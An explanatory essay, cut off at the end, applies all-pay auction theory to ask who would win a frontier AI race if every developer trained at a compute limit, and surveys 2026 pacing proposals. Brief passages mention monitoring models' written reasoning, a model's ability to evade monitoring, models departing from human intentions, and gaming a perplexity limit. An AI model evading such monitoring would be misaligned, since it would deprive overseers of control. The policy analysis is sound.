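# What decides a frontier AI race when every developer trains at the compute limit

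## Training-compute limits and what it means to train at one

A training-compute limit is a ceiling on the number of arithmetic operations that a developer may use to train any one AI model. Advocates want it to slow the development of "frontier" models, the most capable ones, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and a few other companies build. For years the surest way for such a company to get ahead was to train on more compute than its rivals. If the ceiling were low enough to constrain these companies, each would have reason to train right up to it, and compute would no longer determine who leads. The standard assumption in contest theory is that a coin toss decides such a tie. Among real developers, the lead could instead depend on factors such as better data and training methods, stronger researchers, a quicker release or a larger customer base.

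The case is partly hypothetical. Developers are racing, and there are proposals to restrain the race, but as of early December 2026 the public record shows no binding compute limit on the leading developers in the United States or the European Union.

### How developers build a frontier model

A frontier model begins as a neural network, a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. In pretraining, the network predicts each next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous body of text, and the training software adjusts the parameters to make the right token more likely. The model's average error on text held back from training is its pretraining loss, and lower is better. Researchers often quote this as "perplexity" or "log-perplexity". In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), describes most other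 techniques as ways of harnessing the intelligence that pretraining produces.

A pretrained model can continue a text but is not yet much use as an assistant. Post-training turns it into one, now mostly through reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the software adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, by Anthropic's chief science officer (Kaplan, 2026), lists solving science problems, writing code, and being helpful, honest and harmless among the things this stage teaches.

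The developer then runs the finished model for customers and its own staff, which takes inference compute. The developer can get better answers by using more inference compute to let the model reason for longer. The software around a model can also make it more capable without further training. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, gives the example of Claude Code, which makes Anthropic's model far better at programming by connecting it to outside tools.

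### Counting the operations

The unit of training compute is the floating-point operation, or FLOP: one addition or multiplication of the numbers inside the network. For the usual kind of language model a rule of thumb gives the pretraining total:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six comes from what the hardware does with each token. To make a prediction, it multiplies each parameter by some number and adds the result to a running sum, which makes two operations per parameter. Working out how each parameter ought to change costs about twice as much, so four more. (Many recent models use only some of their parameters for any given token, and the rule then counts only those.)

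For a model with 500 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens, the rule gives 6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If each AI chip has a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second and runs at 40% of that in training, a cluster of 50,000 chips would finish the run in about 35 days.

Training compute also includes post-training, which the standard method, according to Epoch AI, adds to pretraining. When European legislators drafted the EU's AI Act, pretraining made up 90 to 99% of the total, so the rule of thumb covered nearly all of it. It now covers less, and the sum can also leave out compute used to produce what a model learns from. In distillation, a small "student" model learns to imitate the outputs of a larger "teacher", but regulators typically count only the student's run. DistilBERT, an early case, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the teacher's training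 compute. Models can also learn from text written by another model. For a model named phi-4, producing such text took about a quarter of the pretraining compute budget. The AI Act counts that compute, while President Biden's executive order on AI, no longer in force, did not. Epoch AI also found that existing rules leave out the compute behind reward models, the separate models that grade answers during reinforcement learning.

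These gaps are a nuisance under a reporting rule, but they would matter much more under a ceiling, because a developer at the limit would want to move work into whatever the definition leaves out. Two models could then count as having equal compute under the accounting rules in force even if their developers had used different amounts.

### What a limit would fix, and what it would leave free

Suppose the limit were 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP and covered both stages. The developer in the example could train its 500-billion-parameter model on 20 trillion tokens, a model twice as large on half as much text, or a model half as large on twice as much text. Any post-training would have to come out of the same total. The limit fixes only the total compute, not the quality of the text, the design of the network or the efficiency of the training method, and any of these can make one model better than another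 trained with the same amount of compute.

The limit also doesn't restrict the size of a developer's chip fleet. A company with 500,000 of those chips could in principle finish the permitted run in three and a half days, then use the whole fleet for research experiments and serving customers. It could also train several models at the limit and release the best, while a rival with 50,000 chips was still on its first run. So a limit on each model equalizes how much compute developers can use to train a single model, but leaves them as unequal as before in every other use of compute.

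### Why an AI race resembles an all-pay auction

In an all-pay auction, the highest bidder wins the prize, but every bidder pays what they bid, including the losers. Economists use this model for contests in which competitors can't recover their effort whether they win or lose, such as lobbying, lawsuits and research races.

Suppose two developers compete for a market worth $10 billion, and one spends $3 billion on its model while the other spends $2 billion. The bigger spender takes the market and comes out $7 billion ahead. The other loses its $2 billion and would have done better to spend either slightly more than its rival or nothing at all, which drives the bidding up. If neither is allowed to spend more than $1 billion, both may well spend exactly that, and the standard auction model breaks the tie with a fair coin.

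Training a frontier model fits this picture in the most important respect. The developer commits chip time, electricity and months of work before it knows where the model will rank, and it can't recover them if a rival's model is better. The picture fits less well in other respects. A developer in second place can still sell its model, and it keeps its chips and much of what it learned. The largest training run also doesn't always produce the best model.

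### What there is to win

The auction model has one prize. The AI race has several, and a developer can win one while losing another.

The most visible way to lead is to have the best model, as judged by benchmarks or users. At equal compute, this lead should go to the developer with the best data, training methods and post-training. It is also the easiest kind of lead to lose, since it lasts only until a competitor releases a better model.

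A company with the second-best model can still earn the most revenue if it has a lower price, more reliable service or a product that people already use at work. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, relays reports that Anthropic's leaked prospectus laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion, and that OpenAI was seeking money at a valuation of roughly $1.4 trillion. Both valuations are bets on future business, and a narrow lead on a benchmark would not be enough to justify them.

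Another prize is being the first to automate AI research. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because it was increasingly able to build the next generation of AI. If that process feeds on itself, a small lead could widen instead of closing, and the race would come much nearer to the winner-take-all contest of the theory. A company's researchers, its experiments and models that the public may not have seen would then break the tie. Developers already guard information about this work. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the evaluation group METR, examined how far AI was speeding up research at the company. It reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that the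 information could accelerate other developers.

Amodei also has a less commercial reason for wanting the lead. In a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that a company with good safety practices pushes competitors more strongly to follow its example when it is ahead.

### Where limits stand in December 2026

The best-known laws that refer to training compute use it to decide which models face extra requirements. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained on more than 10²⁵ FLOP counts as a possible systemic risk, and its developer takes on extra duties. Biden's executive order required developers to report models trained on more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Neither stopped anyone from training a larger model, and Epoch AI defends compute thresholds for the same limited purpose, as a way to identify models that deserve scrutiny.

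Proposals for an actual ceiling come from outside government. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants to halt the race to superintelligence, published a draft international agreement that would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a sixtieth of the run in the worked example. A limit at that level would certainly constrain developers, but it would also put new models well behind those already in use, making it much harsher than a ceiling near the present frontier.

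The AI proposals that made news in Congress in 2026 differed from training-compute limits. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a bipartisan House draft that would override state AI laws for three years. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that Senate negotiators wanted a legal duty of care for AI companies and a power to block unsafe models. As reported, the shutdown and blocking powers would be triggered by danger, not a count of operations. A power to block could still decide a close race, because a developer whose model the government holds back loses time to one whose model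 passes.

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a softer agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Basu describes it as a one-page, deliberately light document that asks for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent board oversight. President Trump called it "morally binding", but Kanchwala writes in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* that it is voluntary and creates no legally binding rules.

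#### The debate over pacing

Since September, the developers' argument has been about "pacing", and mostly about measures other than training compute. Amodei's first essay proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, and governments would then seek agreement with authoritarian states. He said explicitly that pacing does not mean halting training. His second essay, in November, outlined principles for legislation, including a speed limit to prevent full "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems build their own successors. Amodei also claimed that coordinated pacing would allow more time for safety work without the developers losing their commercial advantage. In effect, he predicted that a shared limit would preserve the existing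 order among developers rather than leave the outcome to chance.

On 22 November, Pachocki proposed "common limits" based on pretraining loss and other measurements. Developers would commit not to cross these limits until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone, such as a successor to today's practice of monitoring a model's written reasoning. Pachocki expected further transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of around 0.68 to 0.7 on OpenAI's measure. Time may be short, because Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) estimate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's loss has recently fallen about seven times as fast as before.

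A compute limit is much easier to define than a loss limit, but it would not restrict gains from getting more out of each operation, which seem to account for much of the recent acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a commentator who posts as Tenobrus making this argument for limiting loss. The choice of limit also changes who gains. Under a compute limit, a developer with better pretraining methods ends up with a better pretrained model than its rivals, whereas under a loss limit it has to stop at the same loss as everyone else and its better methods only let it get there with less compute.

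Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quickly objected that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token and would make them look nearer to any fixed limit. People at OpenAI replied that this was easy to adjust for, and they are probably right. Deliberate gaming looks harder to rule out. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a very capable model that never uses the letter Z, which would make its measured perplexity infinite. An auditor would catch that trick but might miss a subtler one. They also worry that companies will discover methods during a slowdown that they cannot yet use, so progress could jump back towards its old trend if the limit were relaxed or one company broke it. They still support the proposal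 as a start.

*Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, describes Kaplan's reply for Anthropic on 4 December, which welcomed the idea but named three drawbacks. The first is that loss does not reflect what reinforcement learning adds. The second is that a developer can easily make the loss worse without weakening the model. The third is that a limit on pretraining alone could push companies to put more into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that depart from human intentions. Kaplan would therefore also track a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

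A third approach restricts what a company does with all its chips. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that each company log every job it runs, sort the jobs by whether they advance capabilities, and publish each group's share of compute, perhaps every two weeks, for an outside auditor to check. In their illustration, capabilities research falls from 66% of a company's compute to 20%, and serving customers rises to 51%. Anthropic has moved some way towards such reporting. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes making three things public, including how compute is allocated.

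Supporters sometimes call the Dean and Larsen scheme a "compute cap", which can be confused with a limit on each model's training compute. The scheme would slow research that a per-model limit does not restrict, including experiments that lead to better training methods. But it would not give developers equal research compute. If every company had to limit capabilities research to 20% of its compute, a company with twice as many chips as another would still have twice as much compute for that research.

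## Why contestants bunch at a cap, and when a coin toss decides

The idea that a cap can turn a contest into a coin toss comes from *Caps on Political Lobbying* (Che and Gale, 1998), which models two lobbyists competing for one political favour, such as a government contract, when the law limits how much each may give. The contest is an all-pay auction in which a fair coin breaks ties. Both lobbyists know what the favour is worth to each of them, and they choose their spending at the same time.

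The stronger contestant in this model is the one that values the prize more, which might be an AI developer with more customers waiting for its next release. A cost advantage has the same effect, because a developer that pays half as much for each unit of effort competes as if its prize were worth twice as much. In the example below, with all amounts in billions of dollars, winning is worth v1 = 10 to the stronger developer and v2 = 6 to the weaker one, and m is the cap.

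### Spending without a cap

Each developer would rather spend either slightly more than its rival or nothing at all, so no pair of fixed amounts is stable, and each has to choose its spending unpredictably. In the Nash equilibrium, each developer draws its spending at random from a probability distribution, and neither could do better by changing its own distribution.

The weaker developer will never spend more than 6, because the prize is worth no more than that to it. The stronger one can therefore guarantee a win by spending just over 6, which leaves a profit of 4. In equilibrium it earns exactly 4 on average, and competition pushes the weaker developer's expected profit down to zero. Let F1(b) be the probability that the stronger developer spends b or less, and F2(b) the same for the weaker one. A developer will randomize over a range of amounts only if they all earn it the same profit,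 so for every b between 0 and 6:

10 × F2(b) − b = 4

6 × F1(b) − b = 0

This gives F2(b) = (4 + b)/10 and F1(b) = b/6. The stronger developer spreads its spending evenly between 0 and 6. The weaker one stays out 40% of the time and otherwise spreads its spending evenly over the same range. The stronger developer wins 70% of contests (in general, 1 − v2/(2 × v1)), because it wins by default in the 40% that the weaker one stays out of and wins half of the other 60%. It spends 3 on average and the weaker one spends 1.8, for a total of 4.8.

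### Spending under a cap

A cap above 6 changes nothing. With a cap below 6, the stronger developer can no longer guarantee a win by spending more, because the weaker one can also reach the cap and force a tie. Ties almost never happen without a cap, since either developer can break one by spending another dollar, but developers at the cap can't spend any more.

Take m = 4. It makes no sense now to spend 3.9, because for another 0.1 a developer can reach the cap and win half of the contests in which its rival is there too. So each developer either spends exactly 4 or stays at or below some lower amount, b′. The weaker developer's expected profit is still zero, and that determines b′. If it spends 4, it beats a rival that has spent b′ or less, which happens with probability b′/6, and it wins half of the remaining cases:

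6 × [b′/6 + ½ × (1 − b′/6)] − 4 = 0

The solution is b′ = 2, or 2m − v2 in general. The stronger developer spends exactly the cap two-thirds of the time. The weaker one does so 40% of the time and stays out another 40%. They tie at the cap in about 27% of contests. A cap this loose changes how often each developer spends a given amount, but the stronger one still wins 70% of contests overall and total spending is still 4.8.

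As the cap m falls, so does b′, which reaches zero when m = v2/2, here 3. Below that point both developers always spend the cap, and each has a 50% chance of winning. With m = 2.5, the weaker developer, for whom the prize is worth 6, expects to gain 3 − 2.5 = 0.5. The stronger one, for whom it is worth 10, expects to gain 5 − 2.5 = 2.5. Spending less would mean certain defeat, and neither may spend more. Total spending is 5, slightly more than with no cap.

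The paper became well known for this rise in total spending. The rise occurs only in a narrow range of caps, here between 2.4 and 3, where the weaker developer adds more spending than the stronger one cuts. Che and Gale suggested that a limit on each competitor's research spending could likewise raise the total and bring an innovation sooner. If so, a compute limit meant to slow AI down could speed it up.

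In the model, the level of the cap also determines who would support it. A cap of 2.5 helps the weaker developer but hurts the stronger one, whose expected profit falls from 4 to 2.5. A cap below 1 raises the stronger developer's expected profit above 4, because its savings on the race outweigh its lower chance of winning. Both developers would then prefer having the cap.

### More than two developers

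Without a cap, only the two contestants with the most to gain spend anything. A low cap brings in others. If the prize is worth v1 to the strongest contestant, v2 to the next and so on down, Che and Gale found an equilibrium in which exactly k contestants spend the cap and the rest stay out whenever

vk/k > m > vk+1/(k+1)

The left side means the weakest of the k contestants still profits from a one-in-k chance of winning, and the right side means one more entrant would not profit from a one-in-(k+1) chance.

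Suppose four developers have prizes worth 10, 6, 5 and 4. With a cap of 2.5, two developers train at the cap, since 6/2 = 3 is above it and 5/3 ≈ 1.7 is below. With a cap of 1.2, three do, and with a cap of 0.8, all four do. The strongest developer's chance of winning falls from 70% with no cap to 50%, 33% and 25% under these three caps.

Which developers take part can also depend on what each expects the others to do. With a cap of 2.2, there is another equilibrium in which the first and third developers spend the cap and the second stays out. If the second joined, its share would be a third of 6, or 2, which is less than the 2.2 it would have to spend.

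### A tie-break that contestants can predict

Everything so far assumes that a fair coin breaks ties. Szech (2015), in *Tie-breaks and bid-caps in all-pay auctions*, drops that assumption. Her paper opens with two weightlifters at the 1896 Olympics who lifted the same highest weight. The jury preferred the style of the Dane, Viggo Jensen, and the British delegates, who did not know of any such rule, protested. A tie-break rule can affect how hard contestants try only if they know about it in advance, and under a cap the effect is large.

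Let a be the probability that the stronger developer wins a tie. If both spend the cap, the stronger one expects a × v1 − m and the weaker one (1 − a) × v2 − m. Both always spend the cap only if neither figure is negative, so m cannot exceed a × v1 or (1 − a) × v2. With a fair coin and the values 10 and 6, these limits are 5 and 3, and the lower one is the old threshold. With a = 0.7, they are 7 and 1.8. A cap of 2.5 then no longer produces full bunching, because the weaker developer would spend 2.5 for a chance worth 1.8.

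Szech worked out the equilibrium for every combination of cap and tie-break. Her formulas give these results for the example:

| Cap | Stronger wins, fair coin | Total spending, fair coin | Stronger wins, a = 0.7 | Total spending, a = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 4.8 | 70% | 4.8 |
| 4 | 70% | 4.8 | 84% | 3.7 |
| 2.5 | 50% | 5.0 | 90% | 2.8 |
| 1.5 | 50% | 3.0 | 70% | 3.0 |

At a cap of 2.5, a developer that would win only 70% of ties wins 90% of contests, because its weaker rival stays out 69% of the time and spends the full cap only 21% of the time. So a cap can help the stronger developer more than an open race would, as long as everyone expects that developer to win most ties. The cap also no longer raises total spending. Szech showed that, for any given cap, total spending is lowest when the stronger contestant wins every tie.

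Favouring the weaker developer in ties has the opposite effect. To maximise total spending, a contest designer would let the stronger developer win ties with probability v2/(v1 + v2), or 37.5% in the example, and set the cap at 3.75. Both would spend the cap, for a total of 7.5. If the weaker developer won every tie and the cap were just under 6, the odds would flip, and the stronger developer would win only about 30% of the time.

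#### A small head start

Unlike a favourable tie-break, a better training method lets its owner spend a little less than its rival and still win. *Politician preferences, law-abiding lobbyists and caps on political contributions* (Pastine and Pastine, 2009) studies this kind of advantage in lobbying. The politician slightly prefers one lobbyist's policy, so the preferred lobbyist wins unless the other outspends it by more than a set amount.

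Without a cap, a head start of 0.5 barely helps the stronger developer, whose chance of winning stays at about 70%. With a cap of 2.5, its chance rises to 95%. Its rival can't spend more than 2.5, so the stronger developer guarantees a win by spending anything above 2, and the rival stays out 80% of the time. If the weaker developer has the head start instead, its chance rises from 30% to 95%. Even a tiny head start gives nearly the same result, so the 50% in the original model depends on neither side having any head start. Pastine and Pastine added a fixed amount to one side's bid, whereas a better training method would probably multiply the value of every operation. They expect similar results from any rule that lets the favoured side win with a lower bid.

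They also found that almost nobody spends the full cap in this version, because the favoured side doesn't need to and the other side rarely tries. So a regulator who saw few developers near a compute limit could be wrong to conclude that the limit was too loose to matter.

### When the capped run is cheap

A predictable advantage discourages the weaker developer from competing only when the cap is expensive compared with the prize. With a = 0.95 and a prize of 6, the weaker developer has a 5% chance of winning a tie, which is worth 0.3. It stays out of many contests if the cap is 2.5, but spends the cap every time if the cap is 0.2.

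A real compute limit could well be in the cheap range. The run of 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP described earlier takes 50,000 chips about 35 days, or 42 million chip-hours. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, that is $84 million. If the developer is competing for a market worth $10 billion, a 5% chance of winning is worth $500 million, and the run is worth its cost at any chance above 0.84%. If staff, data and experiments brought the total to $1 billion, the developer would need a 10% chance to break even. But once it had spent most of that money, only the cost of the final run would matter in deciding whether to go ahead.

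So a low limit probably would lead many developers to train at the limit, including some that don't expect to win. But the favourite would still win with the probability its advantage gives it, which is 95% in this example, so an observer couldn't judge how random the outcome was from the number of developers at the limit. The weaker side also needs a real chance of winning to take part. If it knew for certain that it was slightly behind, as in Pastine and Pastine's model, it would stay out even if a run were cheap.

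### A laboratory test

Llorente-Saguer, Sheremeta and Szech (2022), in *Designing contests between heterogeneous contestants*, tested the theory on 240 people, mostly undergraduates, at the University of Bonn. In each round, a computer randomly paired a strong player, for whom the prize was worth 180 units of play money, with a new weak opponent, for whom it was worth 60. Participants played 40 rounds and switched roles after 20. The experimenters paid them for four of the rounds, and they took home €17.58 on average. Each person played under only one of five combinations of cap and tie-break.

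The table compares predicted with actual behaviour, leaving out the first ten rounds in each role, when people were still learning. The odds in the last column follow from the average bids and payoffs.

| Cap | Who wins a tie | Strong player's bid: predicted, observed | Weak player's bid: predicted, observed | Strong player wins: predicted, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 (too high to bind) | Fair coin | 30.0, 33.3 | 10.0, 12.4 | 83%, 78% |
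| 29 | Fair coin | 29.0, 25.2 | 29.0, 20.2 | 50%, 65% |
| 53 | Fair coin | 30.0, 35.2 | 10.0, 17.5 | 83%, 75% |
| 53 | Weak player, 5 times in 6 | 33.3, 25.7 | 47.0, 26.1 | 19%, 46% |
| 53 | Weak player, always | 23.4, 27.0 | 45.2, 31.2 | 13%, 33% |

The cap of 29 tests Che and Gale's coin-toss prediction because it is just below the threshold of 60/2 = 30. Bids did bunch at the cap, with strong players bidding exactly 29 in 84.4% of cases and weak players in 67.9%. But weak players bid zero in 21.9% of cases, and the theory predicts no zero bids. As a result, the cap lowered the strong player's chance of winning only from 78% to 65%, about halfway to even. Total bids were predicted to rise from 40 to 58, but they were 45.4 with the cap and 45.7 without a binding cap.

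I don't think the zeros are strong evidence against bunching in general. In theory, a weak player at the cap gains 30 − 29 = 1 unit on average but has an even chance of losing 29. People who said they were unwilling to take risks tended to avoid the cap. The experiment did not include a cap well below the threshold, which would give weak players a much better reason to stay in.

Results in the tie-break treatments departed further from the theory. When the strong player's chance of winning a tie fell from a half to a sixth, its average bid should have risen slightly, but it dropped from 35.2 to 25.7. Some strong players bid zero, which was a poor choice against their actual opponents. Llorente-Saguer and colleagues think the best explanation is that people reason only a step or two ahead about what others will do. None of the treatments favoured the strong player in a tie, which is the more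 likely case among AI developers. If weak players are discouraged as easily as strong ones, a predictable tie-break would leave even fewer competitors than Szech's formulas suggest.

### When a tie has a value of its own

Some contests leave ties unbroken. In the mid-1980s, for example, the US Air Force split a $10 billion engine contract between General Electric and Pratt & Whitney. Gelder, Kovenock and Roberson (2016) use this example in *All-Pay Auctions with Ties* to introduce a model in which each tied contestant receives a fixed fraction of the full prize.

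A contestant who cares only about the average outcome values half the prize for certain as much as a fair coin toss for all of it, so splitting the prize evenly leaves the threshold for bunching unchanged. But two tied contestants may each get more or less than half of what a sole winner would. If each gets 60%, the weaker developer in the running example stays at the cap as long as the cap is below 3.6, instead of 3. Something like this could happen in AI, where two developers with equally good models can share a market.

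Gelder and colleagues also changed what counts as a tie. In their model, which has no cap and gives both sides the same prize, a contestant must outspend its rival by more than a set margin to win outright. Suppose the prize is 10, a tie gives each side 6, and winning takes a lead of 5. Winning is worth 4 more than a tie but requires spending at least 5 more, so both sides spend nothing. With smaller margins, both sides randomize between trying to tie and trying to win, and a larger margin can raise or lower average spending. *Behavior in All-Pay Auctions with Ties*, by Gelder, Kovenock and Sheremeta, found a similarly uneven pattern in the laboratory when a tie paid each player half the prize.

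With a margin of this kind, developers would gather near a compute limit but have no particular reason to hit it exactly. If customers can't tell a model trained at the limit from one trained with 10% less compute, a developer whose rival is at the limit can use 10% less and still tie.

### How far the result depends on its assumptions

Bunching requires a cap that nobody can exceed at any price. In a comment also titled *Caps on Political Lobbying*, Kaplan and Wettstein (2006) pointed out that contestants can exceed many caps at a cost. After the 1999 Israeli election, for instance, the winning candidate's party paid a $3.2 million fine for breaking the campaign finance laws. If the extra cost of exceeding the cap rises smoothly and equally for both sides, a contestant can again break a tie by paying a little more. Bunching then disappears, and in the running example the odds return to 70%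 and total costs to 4.8. The cap still lowers bids, because part of the money now goes on fines.

Che and Gale (2006) replied that a soft cap can still narrow the gap if one contestant can compete at a lower cost than the other. A penalty such as prison adds the same burden to both, which takes away part of the lower-cost contestant's advantage. So the penalty for exceeding a compute limit matters as much as where the limit is set. A fine that grows with the excess would leave the richest developers in roughly the same position. A ban on releasing any model trained above the limit would come close to the rigid cap in the original contest model.

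Developers can bunch at the cap without knowing exactly what the prize is worth to each other. With two developers and a fair coin to break ties, it is enough for both to know that the prize is worth more than twice the cap to each of them, because a developer that expects its rival at the cap then does best to go there too. The rise in total spending depends more on what contestants know about each other's valuations. Gavious, Moldovanu and Sela (2002), in *Bid Costs and Endogenous Bid Caps*, studied contestants who know only their own valuations. They found that a cap does not raise the average bid when each extra unit of effort costs the same as the last, but can raise it when each extra unit costs more than the last and there are enough contestants.

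Having many prizes also makes the increase less likely. *Bid caps in large contests* finds that a rigid cap always lowers the total cost of competing when there are many unequal contestants and many prizes. That is closer to an AI market in which second and third place still earn money, although the result is for large contests and there are only a handful of frontier developers.

In the original model the bigger spender always wins, which isn't true of training runs. *Bid Caps in Noisy Contests* lets the lower spender sometimes win, and finds that a designer who wants the most total effort should set no cap. This result and the flat totals in the Bonn experiment make it doubtful that a compute limit would increase total spending on the race. The levelling effect has better support, but only where the contestants are nearly equal in everything except how much they would spend.

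That last condition is the hardest to meet in AI. Che and Gale's contestants can compete in only one way, but developers at a compute limit can still compete in several others. Any of these could give one developer a small head start, which would be enough to decide the race without a coin toss.

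## What changes when some kinds of effort stay unlimited

A limit on training compute leaves a developer free to spend as much as it likes on data, training methods, post-training and anything else that improves a model. The simplest way to add this to the auction model is to split the quality of an AI model into two parts:

quality = quality from compute + other quality

The limit caps the quality a developer can get from compute, but not the quality it can get from other kinds of effort. Suppose two developers, A and B, compete for a $10 billion prize, and the one with the higher total quality wins all of it. Assume for now that a run at the limit gives both the same quality, that each developer's cost per unit of other quality is constant, and that both know each other's costs.

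If both developers train at the compute limit, compute adds the same amount to each one's total quality, so the one with more quality from other sources wins. Both have already paid for the permitted run, so its cost no longer affects what they do next. They then compete in an ordinary all-pay auction with no cap on that other quality.

### Who wins the remaining auction

Let kA and kB be what A and B pay, in billions of dollars, for one unit of other quality. Suppose A pays less, with kA = 1 and kB = 2. The equilibrium has the same form as in the uncapped lobbying contest, where the weaker side often stays out.

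Here B stays out of half the contests and wins half of the rest, so A wins 75%. In general,

A's chance of winning = 1 − kA/(2 × kB)

This is the lobbying formula, except that the two sides differ in their costs instead of in how much the prize is worth to them. Each side has a 50% chance of winning only if their costs are equal. If B's cost is 10% higher than A's, A wins 55% of the time.

### How a limit can reverse the odds

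Now suppose B is better at turning money into quality through compute, perhaps because it has cheaper chips, and A is better at everything else:

| Cost of one unit of quality, in $ billion | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| From compute | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| From other sources | 1 | 2 |

Without a limit, both developers get all their quality from compute, because it is cheaper for each of them than other ways of raising quality. B has the lower compute cost and wins 1 − 0.5/(2 × 0.8), or about 69% of contests. When both are at the limit, they can differ only in quality from other sources, and A wins 75% of contests. The limit therefore makes A the favourite instead of B.

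The four costs are hypothetical, and the result depends on the assumptions above. It also requires the two kinds of effort to be independent, meaning that being good with compute doesn't make a developer better at the other kind.

The assumption that the higher total always wins matters less. Hausken (2020), in *Additive multi-effort contests*, adds up each contestant's efforts the same way but lets the lower total sometimes win, with odds that depend on the ratio of the two totals. If each effort has constant returns, a contestant again puts everything into the one that adds the most to its total for the money. With the costs in the table, B would win 62% of contests before the limit and A would win 67% after it. If returns diminish, contestants generally spread their money over several efforts. Real developers pay for data and post-training as well as compute, so a limit would shift their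 spending less abruptly than in this example.

### How tight the limit has to be

Treating compute as already paid for hides how much the level of the limit matters. *The tripartite auction folk theorem* (Levine, Mattozzi and Modica, 2024) gives a rule for two contestants who choose all their effort at once. In an all-pay auction, the contestant that could bid more and still break even if it won makes, on average, a profit, and the other makes none.

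Without a limit on compute, B could afford 20 units of quality for the $10 billion prize and A only 12.5. Suppose the limit allows 2 units from compute. B can buy those for $1 billion and another 4.5 units from other kinds of effort with the remaining $9 billion, for a total of 6.5. A pays $1.6 billion for its first 2 units but can then afford 8.4 more, for a total of 10.4, so A now has the advantage.

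Applying the formulas of Levine and colleagues to a range of limits gives:

| Units of quality allowed from compute | A wins | Total spending, $ billion |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 31% | 6.25 |
| 11 | 47% | 7.90 |
| 9 | 64% | 9.95 |
| 4 | 73% | 7.20 |
| 2 | 74% | 6.10 |
| 0 | 75% | 5.00 |

Any limit above 12.5 has no effect. As the limit falls below 12.5, A's chance of winning rises steadily, and the race is even at only one level. Tightening the limit past that level makes A the likely winner, though an observer who saw an even race under the looser limit could easily expect it to stay even.

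Levine and colleagues also found only one important exception to their rule: a binding cap that makes the two highest possible bids equal. The coin toss arises in this case. A compute limit can't create it while other kinds of quality stay unlimited, because neither developer's total quality has a ceiling.

### When the substitute costs both sides the same

Economists have debated the same question in lobbying. Kaplan and Wettstein's objection to the rigid cap applies when contestants can substitute another kind of effort, as well as when they can break the cap and pay a fine. In one of their examples, the University of Oregon followed the strict rules on recruiting college athletes and spent $3 million on a football locker room instead. In their model, money and effort both count toward a single score, so a cap on money works like a fine. If the cap adds the same cost for both contestants,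 it changes neither their odds of winning nor total spending.

Che and Gale explain why by treating each contestant as choosing how much to spend in total, instead of what score to aim for. If both face the same costs, the cap reduces the score that a given amount of money buys, but it does so equally for both, so the one who spends more still gets the higher score and wins.

Suppose both developers paid the same price for compute and could make up for the missing compute only by licensing text from the same publishers at the same rates. The limit would make both AI models worse. But if B had been the favourite because it had more customers waiting, it would still be the favourite by the same margin.

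The argument fails when the substitute is harder for one side to use. In Che and Gale's reply, the stronger lobbyist is also the better fundraiser, so it relies more on money and less on effort for any given score. A cap can then restrict the stronger lobbyist's highest bids without affecting its rival's. The stronger side's costs rise, the weaker side wins more often, and total costs go up because the contest is closer. Even a cap that restricts both hurts the stronger lobbyist more, because it relies more on money.

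By the same reasoning, a compute limit most hurts the developer that relies most on compute. However, Che and Gale assume that the stronger lobbyist's costs are no higher than its rival's for any mix of money and effort, so a cap can narrow that lobbyist's lead but can't reverse it. The lead reverses in the example above because B is worse than A at producing other quality.

#### Soft money and a favoured contestant

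Even a substitute that costs both sides the same can change the odds if one of them starts ahead. *Soft Money and Campaign Finance Reform* (Pastine and Pastine, 2013) studies a 2002 US law that limited "hard money", which goes directly to candidates and parties, but not "soft money", which goes to independent groups that support them. A politician values soft money less because the group decides how to spend it. As in Pastine and Pastine's earlier model, the politician also prefers one lobbyist's policy.

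Suppose winning is worth 10 to the favoured lobbyist and 6 to its rival. The rival must outbid the favourite by 1 to win, and a dollar of soft money is worth half a dollar of hard money. Under Pastine and Pastine's formulas, the rival's chance of winning is 29% without a cap, 21% with a hard-money cap of 4, and 27% with a complete ban on hard money.

Under a cap of 4, the favoured lobbyist never needs soft money, but its rival needs it for its highest bids, so only the rival pays the higher price. Below 4, the favoured lobbyist starts to need soft money too, and a tighter cap then raises its costs by a larger proportion than its rival's.

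A developer whose customers would choose its product over an equally good one is like the favoured lobbyist. It would gain most from a moderate compute limit that often restricted its challenger but never the developer itself. A much tighter limit would reduce that gain.

### Whether total spending falls or moves

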